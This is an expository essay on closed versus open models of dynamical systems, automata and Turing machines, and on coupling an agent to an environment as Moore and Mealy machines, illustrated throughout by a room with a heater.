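# Closed and open models of a world: how dynamical systems, automata and Turing machines are changed so that an agent can act on them and be acted upon

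## What makes a model closed or open

A dynamical system is a mathematical model of something that changes over time. It consists of a set of states and an update map, which takes each state to the state one step later. A state is everything about the present that affects what happens next. If the map is f and the system starts in state s, its trajectory is the sequence s, f(s), f(f(s)), and so on. Astronomers model planets this way, ecologists model populations this way, and a computer running a program also fits the description.

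Most of these models are closed, meaning that the present state and a fixed rule determine the next state, or at least its probabilities, without outside input while the model runs. In an open model, the next state also depends on values that the model does not determine, so the update map f(s, i) takes both a state and an input. Willems (1998), in *Open Dynamical Systems and their Control*, makes the same distinction for continuous time. A closed system has an equation of the form dx/dt = f(x), so the law and the initial state x(0) determine its whole evolution. The evolution of an open system also depends on what the environment does. Smithe (2022), in *Open dynamical systems as coalgebras for polynomial functors*, defines a closed system in a way that covers both discrete and continuous time. The definition requires one map for each duration, such that running the system for t and then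 for s gives the same result as running it for s + t. In discrete time, the one-step map determines all the others.

An agent is the part of an interaction that selects actions, and its environment is everything those actions affect. This definition doesn't require goals or beliefs, whereas Alex Altair's *My research agenda in agent foundations* describes an agent as something that roughly maximises a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) and has something like a model of the world.

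### A room with a heater

A closed model can be small enough to work through by hand. For example, suppose a room has a temperature y, a whole number from 15 to 25, and a heater x that is on or off. At each step, y rises by 1 if x is on and falls by 1 if x is off, unless that would take it outside its range, in which case it stays the same. Then x is set to on if the new y is below 20 and to off otherwise. The state is the pair (x, y), so there are 22 states, and the two rules together form a single update map.

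Start with the heater on at 17 degrees. The trajectory runs

(on, 17), (on, 18), (on, 19), (off, 20), (on, 19), (off, 20), …

and alternates between the last two states for ever. Every other starting state leads into the same two-step cycle, within six steps at most. Some of the 22 states can only be starting states. The pair (off, 17) is one: it has a successor, (on, 16), but no state leads to it, because the rule for x turns the heater on whenever the new temperature is 17. After the first step, then, the temperature alone tells an observer whether the heater is on.

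### Four families of models

Altair works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they behave. He kept needing a general formalism for "stuff happening over time", because optimisation, observation and learning all happen over time, as do the events in the environment that an agent models. His post *Types of systems that could be useful for agent foundations* (2025) sorts the available mathematics into four families.

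The first family is stochastic processes, which model the world as a sequence of random variables, one for each moment. The earlier values determine only a probability distribution for the next one. In a Markov chain, the latest value is enough to determine that distribution. For example, a light bulb that works today might work tomorrow with probability 0.99, and once it fails it stays dead. The state is "working" or "dead", and the rule is a short table of probabilities. If the next value depends on the last two values, the state has to include both.

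Measure-preserving dynamics adds a notion of size to the set of states. The state space is a measure space, usually a probability space, and the update map T must preserve the measure: for any region A, the set of states that T sends into A has the same measure as A. One of Altair's examples is the map that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. It takes 0.3 to 0.6, then to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and back to 0.6. The points that land in the lower half come from two pieces, 0 to 1/4 and 1/2 to 3/4, whose lengths add up to 1/2, the length of the lower half. Most of the theory is about how thoroughly such maps mix the state space. Altair thinks this may matter for agents, since nothing can steer a state towards a target if the dynamics necessarily mix everything up.

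In topological dynamics the state space has a notion of nearness and the update map is continuous. Altair needs this structure to define optimisation by attractors, the sets of states towards which trajectories converge. Symbolic dynamics is the branch that records an observation at each step and treats whole sequences of observations as states. Someone who watches only the heater in the room above, starting from (on, 17), records the sequence on, on, on, off, on, off, …. The standard example is the set of all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s with the shift map, which deletes the first symbol, so 0110… becomes 110…. The shift map is continuous because two sequences that agree on their first ten symbols still agree on their first nine after the shift.

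The last family comes from computability theory. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes one square of a tape at a time. The state is an infinite binary tape together with the machine's finite internal state, and the rule is the machine's finite list of if-then instructions. The first example in Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) is a machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately on a blank tape for ever. It cycles through four internal states, in which it prints 0 and moves right, moves right, prints 1 and moves right, and moves right again. Altair concedes that computability theorists do not usually think of their subject as dynamics.

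The families overlap, as Altair says. The doubling map and the shift are nearly the same system, because doubling a number written in binary moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole part deletes the digit that crosses the point. Altair also calls stochastic processes and measure-preserving systems essentially the same thing from two perspectives. That holds for processes whose statistics stay the same over time, such as repeated coin flips. It does not hold for a working light bulb that is bound to fail, because the chance that the bulb still works falls over time.

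Altair says that none of the four types, as people typically define it, is "open" or "interactive", so each needs modification before an agent can act on it. He offers no argument for this. The control theorist Jan Willems had reached a similar conclusion two decades earlier. In the slides of his lecture *Open Dynamical Systems and Their Origins* (2006), he describes the closed framework as universally used for dynamics in mathematics and physics, and includes chaos theory and cellular automata (grids of cells that update by a local rule) in it. Willems was a partisan who wanted the whole subject to start from open systems, and he complained that the closed framework leaves out laws everyone relies on, such as Newton's second law. That law relates a body's acceleration to a force but does not determine the force. A planet's equation of motion can be solved without outside input only when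 gravity supplies the force as a function of the planet's position.

### Cases that look open

A Markov chain is closed even though each step involves a random draw, because the present state fixes the probabilities of the outcomes. If the light bulb works today with probability p, it works tomorrow with probability 0.99p. This rule has no randomness in it, so the chain is a deterministic closed system at the level of probabilities. Smithe defines a closed Markov chain as a map from states to probability distributions over states.

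Coin tossing can also be modelled as a deterministic system whose state is an infinite sequence of heads and tails generated in advance. At each step the shift map moves the sequence along one place, so that the next symbol becomes the first. An observer who sees only the first symbol sees ordinary coin tossing. Altair mentions the same device for Turing machines, which can get their randomness from a read-only tape of coin flips.

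The finite automaton, which Altair lists as a key example under computability, is a harder case. It is a machine with finitely many internal states that reads a word symbol by symbol, and its transition table has two arguments, the internal state and the symbol. That is the form f(s, i) of an open system. What closes it is the usual way of running it, in which the word exists before the run begins. Consider an automaton that keeps track of whether it has read an even or an odd number of 1s, and give it the word 1101. The pair of internal state and remaining word goes through

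(even, 1101), (odd, 101), (even, 01), (even, 1), (odd, empty),

and each pair determines the next. If a pair whose word is empty counts as its own successor, this is a closed system whose state happens to include the unread input.

So Altair's remark holds for automata only with his qualification about typical definitions. The table on its own is already an open model, and *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) classes Moore machines, a kind of automaton with outputs, as open systems. Whether the input word can be put into the state depends on when its symbols become available. Willems distinguishes signal processing, where it is reasonable to treat the input as a given function of time, from control, where a mechanism usually selects the input based on the system's latest output. If somebody chooses each symbol after seeing how the automaton responded to the previous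 one, there is no finished word to put into the state. One can still close the model by writing down the rule by which that person chooses. Smithe's definition of an open system requires that fixing the input the system will receive for each possible output yields a closed system.

With Turing machines, the confusion is mostly one of vocabulary. The "state" of a Turing machine normally means its internal condition, or control state, which is only a small part of its state in the dynamical sense. Turing distinguished the two. His "configuration" is the control state together with the symbol under the head. It determines the next move but not the next configuration, because the symbol the head meets after moving lies elsewhere on the tape. The next configuration is determined by what he called the complete configuration, which consists of the control state, the position of the head and all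 the symbols on the tape. Each complete configuration has at most one successor.

An update map must give every state a successor, but Turing allowed for configurations from which no move is possible. The simplest fix is to send every halted configuration to itself, as Bruera, Cardona and colleagues (2024) do in *Topological entropy of Turing complete dynamics*. They also keep the head at position zero and slide the tape beneath it, so the state need not include the head's position. *Zigzags in Turing machines* (2010) describes both this version and the one in which the head moves along a fixed tape. Bruera and colleagues show that, with the sliding tape, the update map is continuous if two configurations count as close when they share a control state and their tapes agree near the head. Every Turing machine therefore also belongs to the topological family of systems.

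Turing did consider an open machine in the same paper: the choice machine, which stops at certain points until an external operator makes an arbitrary choice. He distinguishes it from the automatic machine, whose configuration completely determines its motion, and then restricts the paper to automatic machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* calls the requirement that the configuration determine the motion the determinacy condition. This condition makes Altair's remark true of the standard model.

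### Closed, isolated and autonomous

Physicists use "closed" in other senses, and the differences cause confusion. In *Open Systems and Autonomy*, the philosophers of science Ladyman and Thébault (2024) propose to settle the usage by always naming a characteristic quantity. A system is closed if that quantity stays constant and open if it does not. The quantity is energy in mechanics and mass in chemistry. A chemist would therefore call a sealed flask over a flame closed, because no matter gets in or out, although heat does.

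The flask is not isolated, however. An isolated system does not interact with anything else, so it exchanges no matter, energy or information. Strictly speaking, no system smaller than the whole universe is isolated, because nothing blocks gravity. In practice, scientists call a system isolated when outside influences are too small to matter over the period they are studying.

Ladyman and Thébault call a model autonomous if it contains dynamical variables for the system only and its equations for them are well-posed, meaning that they yield a determinate evolution. Autonomy comes in two grades. The equations may contain parameters that stand for the surroundings, such as the strength of gravity in the equation for a pendulum, or they may make no reference to any other system. A model can have either grade of autonomy or be non-autonomous, whether or not its energy stays constant. Ladyman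 and Thébault find a mechanical example of each of these six combinations.

| | Not autonomous | Autonomous, with parameters for the surroundings | Autonomous, without such parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy constant | Bodies under Newtonian gravity that may collide | Pendulum without friction | Spring without friction |
| Energy not constant | Banknote falling through air, damping force unspecified | Pendulum with friction | Spring with friction |

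A model with a fixed update map corresponds to their autonomous model, not their closed one. They call the pendulum with friction open because it loses energy, but its present angle and velocity determine its whole future. The banknote is open in both senses, because the air exerts a force that varies over space and time and that the model does not specify. The colliding bodies fit neither definition at the start of this section. Their model needs no outside input, but its equations stop determining what happens at a collision, much as Turing's machine stops when it has no possible move.

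Usage differs again in the mathematical literature on open systems. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* reserves "closed" for systems with neither inputs nor outputs and calls a system without inputs "autonomous". Whether an agent can act on a model depends only on the inputs. Smithe shows that a system with outputs but no inputs updates in the same way as a closed system, though the outputs let an observer watch it.

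The room with the heater is open by some of these definitions and closed by others. A real room is not isolated, since it leaks heat through the walls and the heater draws current. The amount of heat in it also changes, so Ladyman and Thébault would call it open if energy is the characteristic quantity. But the model of the room is autonomous in their sense, and closed in the sense of having a fixed update map, because x and y determine the next x and y. The cold air outside enters the model only as a parameter, the one degree that the room loses at each step with the heater off.

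## The argument that a closed model has no place for an action

Three premises would support Altair's claim, in *Types of systems that could be useful for agent foundations*, that the standard models need modification before an agent can act on them:

1. A closed model gives each state one successor, or one probability distribution over successors.
2. To model an action is to work out what would follow from the same situation under each of at least two options.
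3. The model's rule must not already settle which option occurs.

If all three hold, a closed model cannot represent an action until somebody adds something to it.

The first premise only restates the definition of a closed model. In the room with the heater, the update map f takes (on, 19) to (off, 20). To work out what would happen if the heater were off at that moment, we need a map with a second argument, so that f(s, a) and f(s, b) can differ.

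The second premise describes what deciding involves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism*, people who deliberate assume that they can perform more than one action. The computer scientists McCarthy and Hayes made this a requirement for intelligent programs in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). A person often decides by evaluating the results of the different actions he can do, and they thought a program must do the same. The program therefore needs an exact sense of "can" in which it has alternatives even though it is a deterministic machine.

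The third premise is needed because giving the map a second argument is not enough to make the model open. Suppose the model has a map f(s, a) and a rule g that picks the action, a = g(s). Substituting g(s) for a gives f(s, g(s)), which depends on s alone, so the model is closed again. McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, works through an example in situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about actions. Result(e, s) is the situation that follows if event e occurs in situation s. It leaves the future branching because it does not specify which event occurs. Statements of the form Occurs(e, s) add that information, and with enough of them only one future remains. In McCarthy's example, a man called John has one action that leaves him with $2 million and another that leaves him with $1 million. Given that John prefers more wealth and does what he prefers, it follows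 that he takes the first.

McCarthy's theory of John is deterministic, but it contains a result for the action John doesn't take. A model can therefore include a rule for choosing and still represent the choice, so the third premise is too strong if it covers the whole model. The model needs a separate map for consequences that includes the options the chooser rejects. A closed model combines the rule for choosing and the rule for consequences into a single map, and nothing in that map distinguishes them.

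### Being acted upon

The same reasoning applies to the system being acted on. A closed model that starts in a given state has one trajectory, or one distribution over trajectories. An agent can act on a system only if what the system does next depends on a value that arrives while it runs. A program that takes no input cannot receive such a value, so it can only play out a fixed sequence.

A chess program that prints Black's moves without reading White's prints the same list in every game, and White can soon play a move that makes the next one on the list illegal. A random number generator would vary the list from game to game, but Black's moves still wouldn't depend on White's.

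In his talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, the AI researcher Drescher (2009) describes a simulated world of this kind. The program specifies the initial conditions and how to calculate everything that happens next, which leaves "no degrees of freedom". People could watch such a world on a screen, but they couldn't play in it.

An action is an input to the environment and an observation is an input to the agent, so both need to be open. A closed agent could still send actions to an open environment, but its actions would be the same however the environment responded.

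### Varying the starting state

One might reply that a closed model already contains alternatives, because it can start in different states. The states (on, 19) and (off, 19) differ only in whether the heater is on. The room goes to 20 degrees from the first and to 18 from the second, and comparing the two shows what difference the heater makes.

This works for one step. Now suppose the heater is stuck off and the room cools through 19, 18, 17 and 16 degrees. No starting state yields that sequence. Only two states have a temperature of 19. From (on, 19) the temperatures run 19, 20, 19, 20, and from (off, 19) they run 19, 18, 19, 20, because the rule switches the heater back on as soon as the room drops below 20. The closed model therefore produces only two of the eight sequences that would be possible from 19 degrees if the heater could be on or off at each of the three steps, whatever the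 temperature.

Like (off, 17), the state (off, 19) can only be a starting state. The model therefore cannot be in that state at step 50, so it has no run that shows what would happen if the heater were off at 19 degrees at that step.

Some philosophers interpret such questions by backtracking, which means supposing that if the act had been different, the past would have been different too. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021), in *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of 'Can'*, consider this as one way to defend free will in a deterministic world. Drescher defines a property that the universe had a billion years ago if the laws of physics lead from its state then to his right hand being up now. If he raises his hand, the past state had the property, and if he lowers it, the past state lacked it. He claims only that a different act goes with a different past, not that he can change the past.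 Even backtracking fails in the room, because no past leads to a heater that is off at 19 degrees.

Whether the starting states include the alternatives also depends on how the modeller chose to write down the state. After the first step, one can infer the heater's setting from the temperature, so a modeller could leave the heater out. The rule would then be that temperatures from 15 to 19 rise by one and temperatures from 20 to 25 fall by one. This model has 11 states instead of 22, and it gives the same temperatures as the original from the first step onwards. But it contains no heater, so nobody can use it to ask what would happen if the heater were off.

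A defender of closed models could instead enlarge the state to include a list of future heater settings, like a tape of coin tosses generated in advance, and delete the rule by which the heater responds to the temperature. Some starting state then yields 19, 18, 17, 16. I think this is a good model, but it is different from the original one.

### Letting chance decide

Randomness seems to supply the alternatives that the stuck heater lacked. Suppose a coin toss sets the heater at every step. All eight sequences from 19 degrees are then possible, and the cooling sequence 19, 18, 17, 16 has probability 1/8. We can also compare options by looking separately at runs in which the heater is off at the first step and runs in which it is on.

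But the model fixes the probability of each sequence, and nothing in it chooses which one occurs. The cooling sequence has probability 1/8 whether or not anyone wants a cold room. Making it more likely would require biasing the coin, and a bias that somebody can set during the run is an input. Comparing runs is also less reliable than it looks, because it works here only if the coin has nothing to do with the temperature. If the heater tended to be off when a window was open, the runs with the heater off would be colder partly because of the window.

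*Possibility and Could-ness*, by the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2008), separates two meanings of "could" that are easy to confuse here. "I could have a heart attack at any time" means the event has some probability. "I could have a heart attack any time I wanted to" is a claim about control, and is false for most people. A random model provides the first kind of possibility. Yudkowsky adds that someone who decided at random would hardly be in control of the decision.

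### Choosing as a process inside the model

A more serious objection is that an agent is part of the world. If the state includes the agent, it includes the agent's deliberation, so the agent's choosing happens as the closed model runs. This is a form of compatibilism, the view that free will is compatible with determinism.

Drescher's simulated world contains an agent with fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. The agent works out what would happen if it moved each way, prefers the fruit and moves towards it. The program determined all of this at the outset. Drescher holds that the agent still chooses, because choice is a kind of computation, and a computer really does add a list of numbers even though the total is already determined.

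Yudkowsky explains "could" using simple planning programs. A planner starts with an initial state, a goal and a set of actions, each of which maps states to states. It marks the initial state as reachable, then every state that an action leads to from a reachable state, until it has marked the goal. Someone who can drive from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, can reach Berkeley from San Jose. On this account, saying "I could do X" means having found a chain of actions that would lead to X. The planner has to treat its own actions as available, or it would have nothing to search through. A person can therefore truthfully say "I could jump off that cliff, if I chose to" even when it is physically impossible that he will choose to.

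When readers objected, Yudkowsky replied that a person can choose even if they could not physically have chosen differently. One reader answered that this was a matter of definition, not fact. That may be a fair complaint about free will, but it matters less for modelling, where the issue is what the modeller has to write down.

The planner's designer has to write down an open model, because a set of actions that each map states to states is the same thing as a map f(s, a). So the objection shows that a closed world can contain a chooser, but the chooser uses an open model of that world to choose.

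Drescher's agent never walks off the cliff, so no step of the simulation confirms the chooser's model, in which walking off leads to a fall. He calls the link between an action not taken and its result the "would be-if" relation, and admits that he has no full theory of it. Soares and Fallenstein, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a decision theory for agents embedded in their environments has to handle counterpossibles, which are suppositions of something logically impossible. A deterministic program has only one output for a given input, so supposing that it gives another contradicts the program.

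McCarthy (2000) defines what an agent can do without referring to its reasoning. He considers a system of automata that send one another signals and receive nothing from outside. To find out what one of them can do, he disconnects its output lines and puts external inputs in their place. The automaton can bring about a condition if some sequence of those inputs would bring it about.

In his example, automaton 2 holds a number that starts at 0. At each step it adds the signal from automaton 1 and twice the signal from automaton 3. Automaton 1 sends a 2 at the first step and a 1 at every step after that, while automaton 3 always sends 0. The number runs 0, 2, 3, 4, … and is never 1. Automaton 1 can make it 1 by sending a 1 at the first step, but it doesn't. Automaton 3 can't, because the 2 from automaton 1 brings the number to at least 2 at the first step, whatever automaton 3 sends, and the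 number never goes down.

So McCarthy, a compatibilist, answers a question about a closed system by building an open one. His definition also applies to things that don't deliberate, such as the heater, which can let the room cool from 19 degrees to 16 by staying off for three steps, although it won't. On Drescher's account, the heater has no choice to make, because its rule reacts to the temperature without comparing outcomes. In his 2005 paper, McCarthy reserves free will for systems that do compare outcomes. A noughts-and-crosses program that chooses its moves by looking ahead has free will in this sense, but one that looks up the same moves in a table doesn't.

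Defining "could" by what an agent considers leaves out most of what people could do, because they never consider it, as Scott Aaronson pointed out in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. McCarthy's definition counts every sequence of outputs, whether or not the agent considers it, but the result depends on where he makes the cut. If he cuts at the joints, a person can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would achieve it. If he cuts at the nerve signals to the muscles, the limits of the muscles rule out the jump, but the person can still ride a unicycle without ever having learned. McCarthy remarks that one could imagine narrower and narrower cuts, until a person can do only what he actually does. At that point the inputs are no longer free to vary, and the model is in effect closed.

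### Optimisation without an agent

Perhaps the study of agents can do without actions. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations. The system is physically closed and includes both whatever does the optimising and whatever it optimises.

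One of Flint's examples of an optimising system is a team of builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. Left alone, the contents of the chamber evolve to include a finished house. An observer can tell the builders, who do the optimising, from the bricks, which undergo it. A tree is also an optimising system, since it grows towards its full size and sprouts again if someone cuts it down, but no part of the tree does the optimising while the rest undergoes it. A set of moving billiard balls is not an optimising system, because a nudge to one ball changes where they all come to rest. The room with the heater seems to be one, since all 22 of its states lead to the same two-state cycle.

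This definition has no place for an agent's options, but the perturbations look like outside influence. Flint imagines someone coming in at night to remove some of the walls. That person is outside the chamber, and the visit doesn't follow from the laws that govern the chamber's contents. Flint also writes that people can use their agency to tip the world into a basin and then let go, which is clearly an action on a system.

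A reviewer of the post argued that the clause about perturbations is redundant, because a perturbation puts the system into a new state. If that state is still in the basin, the system moves toward the target by the definition of a basin. On this reading, robustness describes what happens from different starting states, and a closed model can express that.

Flint's own demonstration, a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting an estimate, fits the reviewer's reading. Flint points out that a programmer can overwrite the estimate mid-run without changing the final answer. Running the program from different starting values is enough to check this. Flint's claim that any value will do is too broad, because from −1 the estimate settles on minus the square root of two, and from 0 it doesn't move.

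However, the reviewer's argument assumes that the perturbations stop. If someone turns the heater off after every step, the room cools through 19, 18, 17 and 16 degrees to 15 and stays there. All of these states are in the basin, and from any of them the room would return to its cycle within six steps if that person left it alone. The builders are in the same position if a vandal undoes each day's work every night. Working out which repeated disturbances a system can withstand requires an open model, with a map f(s, d) that takes the disturbance as an input. Flint's definition doesn't specify how often perturbations may come, so it can be read as applying to either a closed model or an open one.

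### A limit on descriptions

This argument does not show that the world is open, because its premises are about models. A deterministic universe could contain people who describe parts of it with open models, just as Drescher's simulated world contains an agent that considers moves it will never make. Yudkowsky treats possibility as a property of the description, and challenges readers to name the arrangement of quarks that makes it true that a table with three apples could have had four.

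A closed model is adequate when nobody needs to compare options. An astronomer predicting an eclipse, for example, does not need an update map that takes an action as a second argument.

Either kind of model can suit the same object, depending on who describes it. McCarthy's example is a chess program. Superhuman Martians could follow the electronics and calculate its next move, so a closed model would suit them. A human opponent may be able to rule out the disastrous moves but not know which of two others the program will make, so they have to prepare a reply to both.

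## Adding inputs and outputs

The most common way to open a closed model is to give its update map a second argument, so that X → X becomes X × I → X, where X is the set of states and I is the set of inputs. Usually another map produces an output for other systems to receive. The two standard versions differ in what the output depends on.

In a Moore machine the output depends on the state alone. The machine has a set of states X, a readout r: X → O and an update u: X × I → X. In a Mealy machine the output also depends on the current input, so a single map e: X × I → X × O can produce the next state and the output together. An automaton that tracks whether it has read an even or an odd number of 1s can be built either way. If it reads 1101 as a Moore machine, it displays its state before each symbol arrives: even, odd, even, even. As a Mealy machine, it includes the current symbol in its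 count and displays odd, even, even, odd, so the Moore machine gives the same answers one step later.

*A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* writes a Moore machine as one map, S → O × S^I, where S is the set of states and S^I is the set of all functions from inputs to states. This map gives each state an output and a list of successors, one for each possible input. Comparing options in a single situation requires such a list. A starting state alone no longer determines a trajectory, so *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (2025) defines a trajectory of a Moore machine as a sequence of inputs and the resulting sequence of states.

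### Coupling an agent to an environment

Coupling two open systems means making each one's output the other's input. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, give a compact formula for this, on the way to a theorem about when an observer can interpret an agent as having beliefs. The set A of possible actions and the set S of possible observations form the interface. The agent is a Moore machine with states X, readout r: X → A and update u: X × S → X. The environment is a Mealy machine with states Y and a map e: Y × A → Y × S. The coupled system has the state (x, y) and the update map

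h(x, y) = (u(x, s), y′), where (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)).

Here s is an observation, not a state. One time step goes as follows. The agent's state x determines the action r(x). The environment combines that action with its own state y to produce a new state y′ and an observation s. The agent then uses s to update its state. (The paper's definition of coupling writes the environment's map with A and S exchanged, but the formula only makes sense with the types given here.)

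The coupled system is closed because x determines the action, and x and y together determine everything else. Coupling therefore has the same effect as substituting a rule for choosing the action into f(s, a), but the two machines remain separate, so the modeller can study or replace either one.

### The room and the heater as two machines

The closed model of the room splits into two such machines. The heater is the agent. Its states are "on" and "off", its actions are the same, and its readout is r(x) = x. Its update u(x, s) depends only on the observation s, and is on if s is below 20 and off otherwise. The room is the environment, and its state is the temperature y. Its map e raises y by 1 if the action is on and lowers it by 1 if the action is off, except at the ends of the range. It also gives the new temperature as the observation, so s = y′.

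Starting from (on, 19), one step of the coupled system is:

1. The heater's action is r(on) = on.
2. The room's response is e(19, on) = (20, 20), a new temperature of 20 and an observation of 20.
3. The heater's new state is u(on, 20) = off.

So h(on, 19) = (off, 20). In the next step, r(off) = off, e(20, off) = (19, 19) and u(off, 19) = on, which leads back to (on, 19) and completes the original two-state cycle. The formula agrees with the closed map on all 22 states because it applies the same two rules in the same order. The heater changes the temperature, and then the new temperature sets the heater.

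The room on its own now accepts any sequence of settings, including off, off, off starting at 19 degrees, which the closed model could not produce. A modeller can also replace the heater with one that comes on below 17 degrees, or with a person using a switch, without changing the model of the room.

A replacement has to fit the interface, however. This heater would never come on in a room that reported a comfortable temperature in Fahrenheit. *G-systems and 4E Cognitive Science* (2025) raises a similar complaint about a formulation common in robotics. The world's state first updates to x′ = f(x, π(ι)), where π(ι) is the action the agent takes in internal state ι. The agent then updates to ι′ = φ(ι, h(x′)), where h is its sensor map. The heater works the same way, with a sensor that reports the temperature directly. But if the agent moves to another environment, the old sensor map doesn't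 determine the new one, so the modeller has to supply the new one.

### Timing as a modelling choice

Virgo and colleagues use a Moore machine for the agent and a Mealy machine for the environment so that the action, the reaction and the observation all fit into one step. They stress that this is a choice. Nothing about Moore machines makes them especially suitable as agents, and the environment could also have been a Moore machine, with a slight loss of generality.

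In the room, that change affects the behaviour. As a Moore machine, the room shows its current temperature, not the one that the heater is about to bring about, so the heater responds to a reading that is one step old. Starting from (on, 17), the states are

(on, 17), (on, 18), (on, 19), (on, 20), (off, 21), (off, 20), (off, 19), (on, 18), …

and the room now goes through a cycle of six steps between 18 and 21 degrees, where it used to alternate between 19 and 20. The modeller can recover the original behaviour by rewriting the heater's update so that it works out the new temperature from the old reading and the heater's own setting. But this puts part of the room's physics inside the heater.

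The opposite arrangement has a Mealy agent and a Moore environment. *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* models agents this way, with exactly one action in response to each observation. The heater then needs no memory, so it has a single state and outputs "on" if the reading is below 20. The state of the coupled system is just the temperature, which gives the 11-state model that leaves the heater out. But here the heater's setting is present as the action that passes between the two machines, so one can still ask what would happen if the heater were off.

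Turning a Mealy agent into an equivalent Moore agent can require more states, because each state has to split into one copy for each action it can produce. This can multiply the number of states by the number of actions. The heater's single state, for example, becomes two, on and off.

### Loops without a delay

If both machines are Mealy machines, each output may depend on the other within the same step. The two outputs must then satisfy two equations at once. Suppose the action a and the observation s are each 0 or 1, the environment copies the action (s = a), and the agent outputs the opposite of what it observes (a = 1 − s). Then a = 1 − a, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. If the agent instead copies the observation, a = s = 0 and a = s = 1 are both solutions, and the model does not determine which one occurs.

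Lee and Seshia, in *Introduction to Embedded Systems*, treat such a loop as a search for a fixed point, a value that comes back unchanged after one pass around the loop. They call a model ill-formed if any state it can reach has no fixed point or has several. They prefer to reject the loop with two solutions rather than accept it as a nondeterministic system, so that combining deterministic machines never produces a nondeterministic one.

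Even when there is only one solution, it can be hard to find. Suppose the possible values are 0, 1 and 2, the environment copies the action, and the agent swaps 0 and 1 but leaves 2 unchanged. The only consistent value is 2. A simulator that starts with the value unknown can't rule anything out by working forwards, because all three outputs are still possible, so it has to try each value in turn. Lee and Seshia note that many modelling tools reject such models because this search often takes too much computation.

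D'Angelo and Libkind (2025), in *Dependent Directed Wiring Diagrams for Composing Instantaneous Systems*, show why the delay matters. One of their Moore machines holds a number x and adds its input to it. The other holds a number y and replaces it with its input. Each outputs the number it holds. When each machine's output is the other's input, (x, y) becomes (x + y, x) at every step. Starting from (1, 0), the first number follows the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, …. If each machine instead outputs its new number immediately, the first machine's output z is x plus its input. That input is the second machine's output, which is a copy of z, so z = z + x. This equation has no solution unless x is 0, in which case every number is a solution.

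Their remedy is to record which outputs depend immediately on which inputs, and to forbid any wiring in which these dependencies form a cycle. The values at each step then have exactly one solution. The rule is stricter than necessary, since it also forbids the loop with values 0, 1 and 2, which has a unique solution, but it is easy to check without knowing what the machines compute. Two machines wired in a loop satisfy the rule if one is a Moore machine, because its output doesn't depend on its current input. This is why the formula for h works for any Moore agent and Mealy environment with the same interface.

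A one-step delay on either connection also works. The delay is a Moore machine whose state is the last value it received. With a delay, the contradictory loop alternates between 0 and 1, and the two copiers repeat the delay's initial value forever. Lee and Seshia describe a general version of this approach, the time-triggered model, which engineers use in aircraft and cars. Each component receives its inputs at a tick of a global clock, and its outputs don't reach the other components until the next tick.

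### Opening the other families

The same change works for the other kinds of model, though the input plays a different role in each.

| Closed model | Open model | What the input does |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain with transition probabilities P(y, y′) | Markov decision process with probabilities P_a(y, y′) | Selects the table of probabilities for this step; the agent sees the state |
| Hidden Markov model, a Markov chain seen only through observations | Partially observed Markov decision process | Selects the table as above; the agent sees only an observation that depends on the state |
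| Differential equation dx/dt = f(x) | dx/dt = f(x, u), with output g(x, u) | Changes the rate at which the state moves, at every instant |
| One measure-preserving or continuous map T | A family of such maps T_i, one for each input i | Selects the map for this step |
| Symbolic dynamics, a set of symbol sequences with the shift map | Transducer, which turns an input sequence into an output sequence | Affects the output symbols from its own position onwards, never earlier ones |

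A Markov decision process has one table of transition probabilities for each action. In the light bulb example, the action "leave" keeps the old table, while "replace" might use one in which the bulb works tomorrow with probability 0.99, whatever its state today. The definition normally also includes a reward, a number that depends on the state and the action and gives the agent something to maximise, but the chain can be opened without it.

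In a partially observed process, the agent receives an observation whose probabilities depend on the state. Suppose a caretaker can see a bulb only through a frosted window, which looks dark with probability 0.1 if the bulb works and 0.8 if it is dead. If the caretaker knows the bulb worked yesterday and the window looks dark today, the probability that the bulb works is still about 0.93. It falls to 0.58 after a second dark day and 0.14 after a third. The sensible action may well change from "leave" to "replace" over these three days, even though the observations are identical. A good policy may therefore have to depend on the history, whereas in a fully observed process the agent sees the current state, which contains everything relevant to what happens next.

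Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, treat both processes as special cases of a probabilistic transducer, a Mealy machine that maps a state and an action to a probability distribution over pairs of next state and output. If the actions don't affect the outputs, the transducer reduces to a hidden Markov model. In the standard definition of a partially observed process, the observation depends on the state alone, so the process is a Moore machine if the observation is its only output. The reward also depends on the current action, so if the agent receives the reward as part of its observation, the process is a Mealy machine.

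Engineers described systems by their inputs and outputs long before they gave them states, typically computing the output at a given time as a weighted sum of all past inputs. Willems (2008), in *Modeling Interconnected Systems*, objects that such descriptions could not deal with initial conditions and became awkward for nonlinear systems. He dates the change to dx/dt = f(x, u) and y = g(x, u) to about 1960 and credits it to Rudolf Kalman. For a room, the equation might be dT/dt = u − k(T − T₀), where T is the temperature, T₀ the temperature outside and u the heating. An instantaneous loop can occur here too, unless the output g depends on x alone. If g also depends on the current u, and a controller sets u from the current output, the two values have to agree at each instant.

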